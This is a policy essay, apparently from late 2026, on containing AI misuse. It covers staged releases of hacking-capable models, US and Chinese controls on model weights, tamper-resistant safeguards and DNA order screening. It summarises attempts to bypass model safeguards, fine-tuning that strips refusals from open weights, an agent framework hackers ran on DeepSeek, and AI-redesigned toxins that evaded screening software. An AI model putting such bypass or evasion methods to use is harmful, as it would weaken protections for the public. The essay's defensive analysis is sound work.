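Anthropic then moved towards public release itself. On 2 June it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had good enough safeguards for a model of this class. Ten days later it was defending the safeguards on Fable 5, a new model it had already released to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that internal and outside testers, including the American government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's protections, and that none had found a method that worked broadly. Anthropic also admitted that somebody probably would eventually.

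It therefore also relied on monitoring, and kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study misuse. This slightly reduces every user's privacy in order to catch the few who misuse the model.

OpenAI also limits who can use its models for advanced hacking. It says the public version of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September, refuses such requests. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI rates the new model "Critical", the highest level of danger in its safety rules, and is at first offering it only to customers it has approved. The model scored 48.5 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 32.1 per cent for its predecessor.

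Anthropic reorganised its own scheme on 6 October. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, according to Channel NewsAsia. The first is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and is also open to individual researchers and open-source maintainers with a good record. The second adds authorised test attacks and is open only to organisations. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Existing Glasswing members move into this group.

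The defenders' head start on some of the skills that Mythos Preview had in April ended in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Kumari reported that GLM-5.3 did about as well as Mythos Preview on some exploit tasks. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and the first open-weight one came out less than three months later.

Even Z.ai gave defenders a short head start. Axios reports that it let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 first and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and a Firefox fix used to wait 19 days before release, so a defender who started on the first day could barely have finished.

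The staggered releases now protect people mainly against abilities that the newest models have and GLM-5.3 lacks. Each jump in ability starts another buffer period, and defenders may still be finishing repairs from the last one when it begins.

### Who should decide who is protected first?

In April, Anthropic decided which organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful means of defence, without a democratic mandate. Still, it had good reasons to make the decision itself. Only Anthropic knew what the model could do, and no American law gave a public agency the job of distributing it. Waiting for such a law would have taken months that defenders didn't have. The choice of large software makers is also easy to defend, since one fix to Linux can protect millions of machines.

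Another argument for keeping governments at some distance is that intelligence agencies use software flaws to spy on other countries, so an agency that learned of thousands might be tempted to leave some unfixed. A company that wants its partners' software to be safe doesn't have that particular temptation.

But Anthropic has interests of its own. Its launch partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to its model through their cloud services. JPMorganChase got a tool that smaller banks didn't have. Partners who come to depend on the model during the free period are likely to become paying customers. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose unfairly, but an organisation it turned down had no right to an explanation or an appeal.

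The choice was also partly about foreign policy. Anthropic said in April that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Many citizens of democracies would agree, but they normally decide through their governments which foreign countries to help.

The strongest case for a public body is that it could publish its criteria, hear complaints and answer to a legislature. It could also give weight to people who are easily overlooked when counting affected users, such as the patients of a small hospital. Anthropic accepts some of this case, and suggested in April that an independent body with members from business and government might be best placed to do such work in the medium term.

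The American government has become more involved since then, but mostly without setting out such rules. President Trump signed his executive order on AI security on 2 June, a few hours after Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing. The order lets officials help choose a model's first users if its developer volunteers.

Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its more capable relative Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the government's concern. It believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that in the demonstration it reviewed, this method had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

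This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have known more than it said. Still, an unexplained letter is a poor example of democratic control. Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set down in law and based on technical facts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. By August, Anthropic was widening defenders' access to Mythos 5 again.

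Since October, Anthropic and the American government have jointly vetted every member of the most privileged group. An elected government is now involved, but applicants still have no public criteria and no independent appeal. To join this group, a power company outside the United States now needs approval from the American government as well as Anthropic, and its own government takes no part in the vetting.

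A better arrangement might let the developer choose freely for the first few weeks, when speed matters most, and then hand the decision to a civilian agency with no part in spying. The agency would need legal deadlines so that delays didn't use up the buffer. It could also help speed up the slowest step, which is getting updates installed. Anthropic can offer a hospital a better model, but a state can pay for engineers to install the updates and require the makers of the hospital's equipment to keep supplying them.

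## Open weights: China's draft export rules and the American debate

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed requiring companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most advanced Chinese AI models abroad. Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, so Beijing can affect the world's supply more than any other government. Weights are the fourth point in the chain where a state can act, and it has to do so before publication because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. In the United States, companies and officials had been arguing since the summer about whether to restrict open-weight models at all.

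### What Beijing proposed

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries, where China dominates world production, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. The new draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies that companies couldn't export at all and 17 that would need a licence.

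The banned group includes AI tools that write malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, if they can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists powerful AI agents for use in such sensitive settings. The licensed group includes tools that help find software flaws, some chip designs, and the core technology of large models, meaning their weights, source code and architecture. A large model needs a licence if it meets any one of three conditions:

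1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

No Chinese model meets the first condition yet. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the most heavily trained Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, have more than two trillion parameters, but none from DeepSeek or Z.ai does, and a developer can stay under that limit by building a slightly smaller model. The ranking condition will therefore probably matter most, and it is also the vaguest. The ministries don't name a ranking body, and a model could qualify through its overall performance, a special skill, popularity, safety or training efficiency.

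In Toner's terms, a ranking is a frontier target. A model drops out of the top ten when better ones appear, even though it remains just as useful to a criminal. The commerce ministry also plans to remove outdated technology from the catalogue, which makes sense for commercial secrets that lose value with age, but less so for hacking tools.

The ban on malicious-code tools instead targets a fixed capability, and it will be hard to apply to general-purpose models. GLM-5.3 can write exploits, but most of its users want it for ordinary programming. On 20 November, Akin still considered the scope of the controls unsettled.

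For models in the licensed group, the commerce ministry's published answers explain how the treatment would depend on the way a model goes abroad.

| How a licensed model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or an online interface | No licence needed |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence needed |
| As weights that are already public | No licence needed |
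| As newly published weights | Licence, granted automatically |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| As weights handed to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

The fourth row means that Beijing would let companies keep publishing even their best models, unless a ban applied. The ministry promises approval almost as soon as a company files. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it wasn't clear what this would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). But even with automatic licences, the government learns what companies plan to release, and officials can later stop granting the licences automatically.

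China's draft rules treat online access in the opposite way from Washington's June order on Anthropic's models. The Chinese approach suits containment better, because a hosted model stays under its developer's control.

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Before companies sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control, they must register with the commerce ministry and name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. ChinaTalk found no such interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences, according to a state media account summarised in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026).

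The public could comment until 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, defended the plan as a routine revision. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal, so only registration was in force.

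### Hackers who use Chinese models

The ministry gave security as one reason for the rules, warning that terrorists or criminals might get hold of malicious-code tools. But the best evidence of misuse so far concerns hackers linked to China.

In August 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the groups liked DeepSeek because it is capable, cheap and has weak safeguards. One group used it to write exploits, and another used it to map a company's network. TeamT5 hadn't seen an attack that used Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. The firm couldn't always tell which model a group had used, and AI may not explain the whole increase.

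The security company CrowdStrike documented a larger campaign that began on 17 October, the day after Beijing published its draft. In 11 days, a group it calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies and American defence firms. The hackers used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an attack among several agents. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions.

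CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine organisations and continued its attack inside them, fewer than one in twenty of those it targeted. The methods were familiar, and the agents mainly let a small team try them on many more targets. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. This would have cost less than $20 if the group used DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the prices in AISI's test, and if AISI's runs used their full allowance of 100 million tokens.

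These attacks are a weak argument for export controls on weights. Such controls don't restrict a hacker in China who uses a Chinese model. It also isn't clear whether Vapor Panda downloaded the weights or used DeepSeek online. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have watched for such attacks and closed the accounts.

ARTEX shows how little a developer can do after publishing code. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's author withdrew the code in October because of the misuse. Copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

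### What Chinese companies changed

Chinese developers acted before the rules were final. In November the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

The draft is a plausible reason for these decisions, but may not be the only one. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by late July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and one option was to forbid public release. Alibaba had also kept earlier top models such as Qwen3-Max closed, and a company that has to earn money from its best model has a commercial reason to keep it closed.

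Fear of misuse may have played a part too. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Tencent's and Moonshot's changes will be hard to judge until outsiders test how much hacking ability the models still have and whether users can restore what was removed.

If the changes are real, they matter more than the automatic licences. The four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in hacking could widen if the main open-weight developers deliberately limited their models' hacking ability, even while they caught up in everything else. But DeepSeek, which hackers favour, isn't among the companies that Ding and Anderson say have reduced that ability.

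### The American argument

In July 2026, some American officials reportedly wanted to ban companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies responded with a joint letter supporting open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter compares open models to open-source software, which runs most of the internet and is also used by the American armed forces.

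Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also points out, in favour of open weights, that only they let a person truly own an AI system, because a company can change or withdraw a closed one at any time. But the essay accepts that open weights make gatekeeping impossible and so help criminals. Nvidia and dozens of other organisations argue that defenders also need models they can inspect and run on their own machines. Shivam notes that Nvidia profits when more people run AI, because they buy its chips.

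Some people accused Anthropic, which sells only closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic replied in a statement on its website that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. This position would still allow limits on models that have such capabilities, which is consistent with Anthropic's warnings about GLM-5.3.

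The two sides largely agree on the extreme cases. Almost nobody objects to publishing a small model that summarises documents, and few people would defend publishing one that could guide a novice through making smallpox. They disagree about where to draw the line, who should draw it and how much evidence of danger to require. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a graded system in which a developer may release more of a model as it shows that release is safe. Someone would have to judge the evidence for safety. The federal testing framework could have been a start, but it reportedly excludes open-weight models.

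Bills in Congress have mostly dealt with other parts of the problem. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, probably including downloads of model weights. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies, with some exceptions. Either bill could protect American users from hidden flaws or political bias in Chinese models, but criminals abroad could still use them.

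An earlier bill, the ENFORCE Act of 2024, would have given the Commerce Department clearer powers to license exports of AI systems. A House committee approved it, but it never became law. Companies still worry about what Congress might do. On 2 December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, stressing their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

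### What American law can reach

The Commerce Department can require a licence to send unpublished weights to a foreign company, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for some closed models. But because export law generally doesn't cover what is already public, a developer can avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights. To prevent this, the department would need a rule against publication, like the encryption rules of the 1990s.

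Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, most obviously large cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips. A state could forbid them to host a dangerous model or to serve particular customers. Such bans would affect a foreign company that needs thousands of chips much more than a criminal group that has only sixteen.

The government's powers are uncertain even for closed models, because it isn't settled whether letting a foreigner use a model on an American server counts as an export. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic assumed that it does, but a bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities shows that the department had withdrawn the order by early July, so the case is unlikely to settle the question.

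A rule against publishing weights would also raise a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. Daniel Bernstein's case may not settle this, because it was about source code, which programmers can read, unlike weights. One reason to treat weights as speech is that researchers publish them so that others can study a model, and no description can replace them for this purpose.

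Weights could count as speech and still be subject to regulation. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court might treat a model that writes exploits the same way. It would probably be less likely to uphold a rule aimed at the political content of a model's output.

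Vagle thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, whatever the courts eventually decide. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and the court must rule promptly. A licensing office for weights could meet these conditions if it reviewed only a few very capable models a year, but not if it had to review every altered model that a student uploads.

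A ban on downloading Chinese models would affect Americans' right to receive information, even if Moonshot had no rights under the American Constitution. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only if the addressee asked for it. A model differs from a pamphlet, but the government would still have to explain why a narrower measure, such as keeping Chinese models out of power stations, wasn't enough.

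### Countries that rely on open models

Many countries can't afford to train a frontier model. With open weights, a bank or ministry can keep its data on its own servers, and no foreign company can raise the price or switch the model off. The June order showed that the risk of a shutdown is real when it led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* connects the Chinese draft to this kind of independence, known as AI sovereignty, and describes the draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. If Beijing makes that shift, countries that built on Chinese weights will find that they were only partly independent. They can keep the models they have already downloaded, but they rely on a foreign company, and now on a foreign ministry, for the next version.

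Shivam reports that many Indian businesses use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and that the draft wouldn't force them to stop. But a company that can't get newer weights will fall behind competitors who pay for closed models, and will have weaker tools for defending its software. China's commerce ministry has also promised easier terms for technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, so access to the best open models could depend partly on good relations with Beijing.

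*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) raises the question of sovereignty for a ban on open-weight models as well. Such a ban would put part of the burden of containment on countries that had no say in the decision, and would give them a reason to build their own open models or buy them elsewhere. Nvidia has already brought together several developers, including France's Mistral and India's Sarvam, to build open frontier models.

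### Protection inside the weights

A developer can also try to make the weights less dangerous before publishing them. Retraining removes ordinary refusals, so researchers have tried two stronger methods: keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, and making the model resistant to later changes.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the first method in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first searched the training data for terms linked to biological threats, used a second program to check the documents containing those terms, and removed the ones it flagged as dangerous. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing for training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

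They then tried to undo the protection by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. It lasted more than ten times as long as earlier protections, which developers had added after training. This is probably the most encouraging published result for open weights. But at the rental prices used earlier, the computing for this attack would cost about $25, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protection would hold against a rich and patient attacker. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may infer more from the remaining data. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if somebody gave it to them.

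The second method is to simulate tampering repeatedly during training and adjust the model's weights so that the tampering fails. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) did this with a model of 8 billion parameters and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of training intended to remove them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this and another method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that modest changes to the test could make the protection fail. A safeguard that survives its designers' own attacks may therefore be much weaker than it looks.

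Filtering should work better for biology than for hacking. Texts on how to make a virus more dangerous form a small part of the training data, and most customers won't need them. But a model learns to attack software partly by learning to write it, so a developer that removed everything useful for hacking would have a poor programming assistant. Tencent and Moonshot can avoid training their models specifically on exploits, but the models will still be good at programming, and others can train them further. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect".

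Since no protection is certain, a developer should test how dangerous its model can be made before publishing the weights. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes how they trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copies still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, they were at most slightly more capable than other open models.

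That comparison with other open models is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. It is less reassuring over many releases, because each developer can release a slightly more dangerous model and so raise the baseline for the next. A fixed limit on what the most dangerous altered copy can do would avoid this problem, but developers who followed it would lose customers to competitors who didn't.

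### When one publisher is enough

Controls on release depend on the least cautious developer that can build the model. Suppose ten companies could build a dangerous model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. If China and the United States regulate eight of the companies and cut the chance for each to 1 per cent, the total falls to 25 per cent. This is a large improvement without a worldwide treaty, and most of the remaining risk comes from the two unregulated companies.

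The improvement doesn't last if more companies fall outside the rules. With ten outside instead of two, the chance of a release rises back to 68 per cent. As training gets cheaper, more countries will have a company that can build such a model, and some of their governments will want it published to protect their independence.

China and the United States could therefore achieve more together now than they will be able to later. They could require developers to attack a copy of each very capable model before release, filter out the most dangerous biology, and give defenders a few months' notice. This would restrict a handful of companies and leave nearly all open models unaffected. Beijing's registration system already gives it some notice of upcoming models, but the automatic licences wouldn't give defenders any extra time, whereas Z.ai's voluntary delay of GLM-5.3 gave them two weeks.

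## Screening DNA orders: defence outside the model

DNA orders are the fifth place in the chain where a state can act. A company that sells DNA can check the order and the customer without knowing whether the customer used an AI model, or which one, so these checks still work after somebody publishes a model's weights.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the misuse of AI into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation acts on the last three stages and leaves the spread of AI as it is. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence stops the attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

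Suppose terrorists use AI to attack a power grid. Police in different countries can agree to help each other find and prosecute them (avoidance), the grid's operator can repair its software (defence), and hospitals can keep generators (remedy). If the terrorists try to engineer a virus instead, a DNA company can refuse their order, vaccines and clean indoor air can prevent infections, and spare hospital beds can help save some of the people who fall ill.

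In this account, resilience is a society's capacity to keep adapting. Governments and companies have to identify a threat, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, then start again when the threat changes. Bernardi and colleagues admit this can be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after most people understood the harm.

### How a company checks an order

DNA stores information in a sequence of four chemical letters. A scientist can send a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it back. Laboratories do this every day for work on medicines, vaccines and crops. In 2002 researchers in New York State showed the danger by building a working poliovirus from made-to-order DNA, without using a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how this experiment changed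 the policy debate.

When an order arrives, software compares it with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also checks who the customer is, whether the institution exists and whether the stated purpose makes sense. If the software flags something, an employee investigates and decides whether to fill, refuse or report the order. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the risk depends on who is ordering as well as what they order. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus.

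The main expense in screening is staff. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed replacing human review with an automatic comparison against a list, which would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the proposal within months, after criticism. False alarms add to the cost because each one takes up a reviewer's time, and they may also delay an honest scientist's work. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, a standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34 per cent of results wrongly suggested a pathogen or toxin of concern.

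Most of this screening has been voluntary. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the industry's common protocol "largely an honor system" (*It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). A company that skips the checks saves money and may win an order that a careful competitor has delayed or turned down.

### How well the checks work

In 2006 a reporter for the Guardian, using an invented company name, bought a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped him make the order as harmless as possible. At the time, many companies screened only some of their orders, or none.

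In a later, larger test with a similar result, researchers tried to order pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 providers were willing to supply them. The industry disputed what this proved. A sale isn't always a screening failure, since a company may recognise the sequence, check the customer and find a genuine research group. But a state can't rely on a system in which so few providers refuse.

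AI has made dangerous DNA orders harder for screening software to detect. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 toxins and other proteins of concern. They generated more than 70,000 variants, intended to keep each protein's structure while changing its sequence. The kind of software that DNA companies use missed thousands of them. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on a fix, after which the tools flagged 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work.

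This was all done on computers. Nobody made the proteins to see whether they were still toxic, so many of the missed 3 per cent may be harmless. Toxins also don't spread from person to person, and designing a whole virus is much harder than redesigning one protein, though it may get easier. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study from August 2026 in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of a kind that infects bacteria.

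The repair took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, and the team kept its work quiet until DNA companies had the new version. This was easier than repairing the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, because the fix had to reach an industry rather than millions of computer users. The same group later gave four repaired tools a harder test, described in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two exceeded the American requirements of the time, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

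These are good results for defenders, but they won't last without maintenance. Most screening compares orders with a database of known sequences, and AI may produce dangerous designs that resemble nothing in it. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* predicts that screeners will need their own AI to deal with such designs.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

How much screening matters depends partly on how many people could make use of the DNA. The best evidence is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and published in 2026. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks modelled on making a virus. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

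AI made no clear difference. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but even the largest difference, 69 per cent compared with 55 per cent, could have been due to chance.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could have detected only a very large effect. A standard calculation from these figures gives a range of possible effects, from AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The trial is therefore good evidence against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could turn almost anybody into a competent virologist, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

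This result is weaker evidence about later models. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. A more accurate model could correct the bad instructions that some novices followed, though it might not help much with clumsy handling of the equipment. Open-weight models have since overtaken the closed models of mid-2025 on general tests, so more accurate advice may now be free.

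The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps a trained biologist, who already has the practical skills and may need help with only one difficult step. Its novices had no robot to do the work. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein and cut its cost from $698 to $422 a gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. If such laboratories become common, they will need to check their customers as DNA companies do.

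### Who has to screen

The United States first tied screening to public money in 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department page, explains that scientists with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took about 18 months.

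The new US policy on DNA screening came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

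Companies, private laboratories and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from any supplier, whether or not it screens orders. Suppliers that also sell to federally funded customers may decide to screen everybody, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. No company sees these orders, so the check has to happen inside the machine. New machines must not run any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, is concerned that this requirement does nothing about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange those machines but doesn't require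 it. As the machines get cheaper, the state will have many more places to check, much as it does when AI models spread.

A Senate bill, S. 3741, would make the Commerce Department require gene synthesis providers to screen orders, whoever their customers are, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has a similar bill. Support for a law is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of an open letter, along with leaders of American DNA companies. Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, is therefore asking for mandatory screening, which his ten steps barely mention.

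Europe is further from binding rules. The European Commission included screening in its proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, but the proposal will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Britain published voluntary guidance for companies in October 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to meet them to sell to American customers. Pan and Cheng point to an existing legal basis for going further, a UN Security Council resolution that obliges every state to pass effective laws to stop terrorists from acquiring biological weapons.

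Screening restricts liberty less than most forms of containment, since few people ever order DNA. Those who order it lose some privacy, because a record of their research stays on file for years and a flagged order may reach the FBI. A badly drafted law can do more harm. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, and defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably covered the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that an ordinary sale could make them accomplices.

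Openness about screening results is harder to achieve. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen, 90 per cent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, and enough secrecy that an attacker can't tell which providers are careless. The full results therefore can't be made public, as restaurant inspection results normally are, so a legislature would need to review them in private.

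### DNA and uranium

Like enriched uranium, DNA cannot be downloaded, but it is much harder to control. Nuclear inspectors track material in kilograms, while an order of DNA may weigh less than a grain of sand, and a working virus makes its own copies. Orders have to be checked before the sale because inspectors cannot track the DNA afterwards by measuring stocks.

Uranium enrichment also needs a plant that is hard to hide. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon observes that biological laboratories lack this "large, distinctive" physical presence, and that states have never agreed on how to verify the treaty against biological weapons. He nonetheless supports screening people who want to use advanced synthesis tools.

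A group could also make a biological weapon without synthetic DNA. Dangerous pathogens exist in nature and in laboratory freezers, and Gronvall notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Blocking access to synthetic DNA therefore closes only one route to a biological weapon, though perhaps the most convenient, whereas no country can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium.

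Screening has some advantages over nuclear inspection. Software can check every order, while inspectors visit a plant only occasionally. The controls also don't depend on agreement between rival governments, and many of the companies subject to them are asking for stricter ones.

### Many defences or one chokepoint

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening DNA orders. They argue that keeping AI capabilities rare is a brittle strategy because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, leaving a society that had prepared nothing else badly exposed. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and a society can put obstacles in the way of each. Besides screening, they suggest tracking access to dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for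 gaps.

DNA synthesis is a chokepoint, as Wittmann and colleagues say. That doesn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because they want screening to be one obstacle among several. Unlike limits on AI models, screening also works against an attacker who learned biology at university. And it burdens people who buy risky materials rather than everyone who uses AI. This matters to Kapoor and Narayanan, who want a special justification for restricting people who have done no harm.

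Kapoor and Narayanan take their main historical evidence from computing. When worms began to spread through the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded by testing their software automatically, paying people who reported flaws and getting better at sending out updates, and nobody restricted access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful and that government help might have made it less so.

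A society has less room for error with a contagious disease than with damage to its websites, where it can recover from a good deal of harm while it learns. If infections double every five days, 100 cases become more than 100 million in 100 days, the time in which international health bodies hope to develop a new vaccine. The first authorised vaccine against COVID-19 took about 11 months. A real epidemic slows as people stay at home or become immune, but it can still easily spread faster than health authorities can respond. Bernardi and colleagues similarly warn that AI in general may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of the damage may be irreversible.

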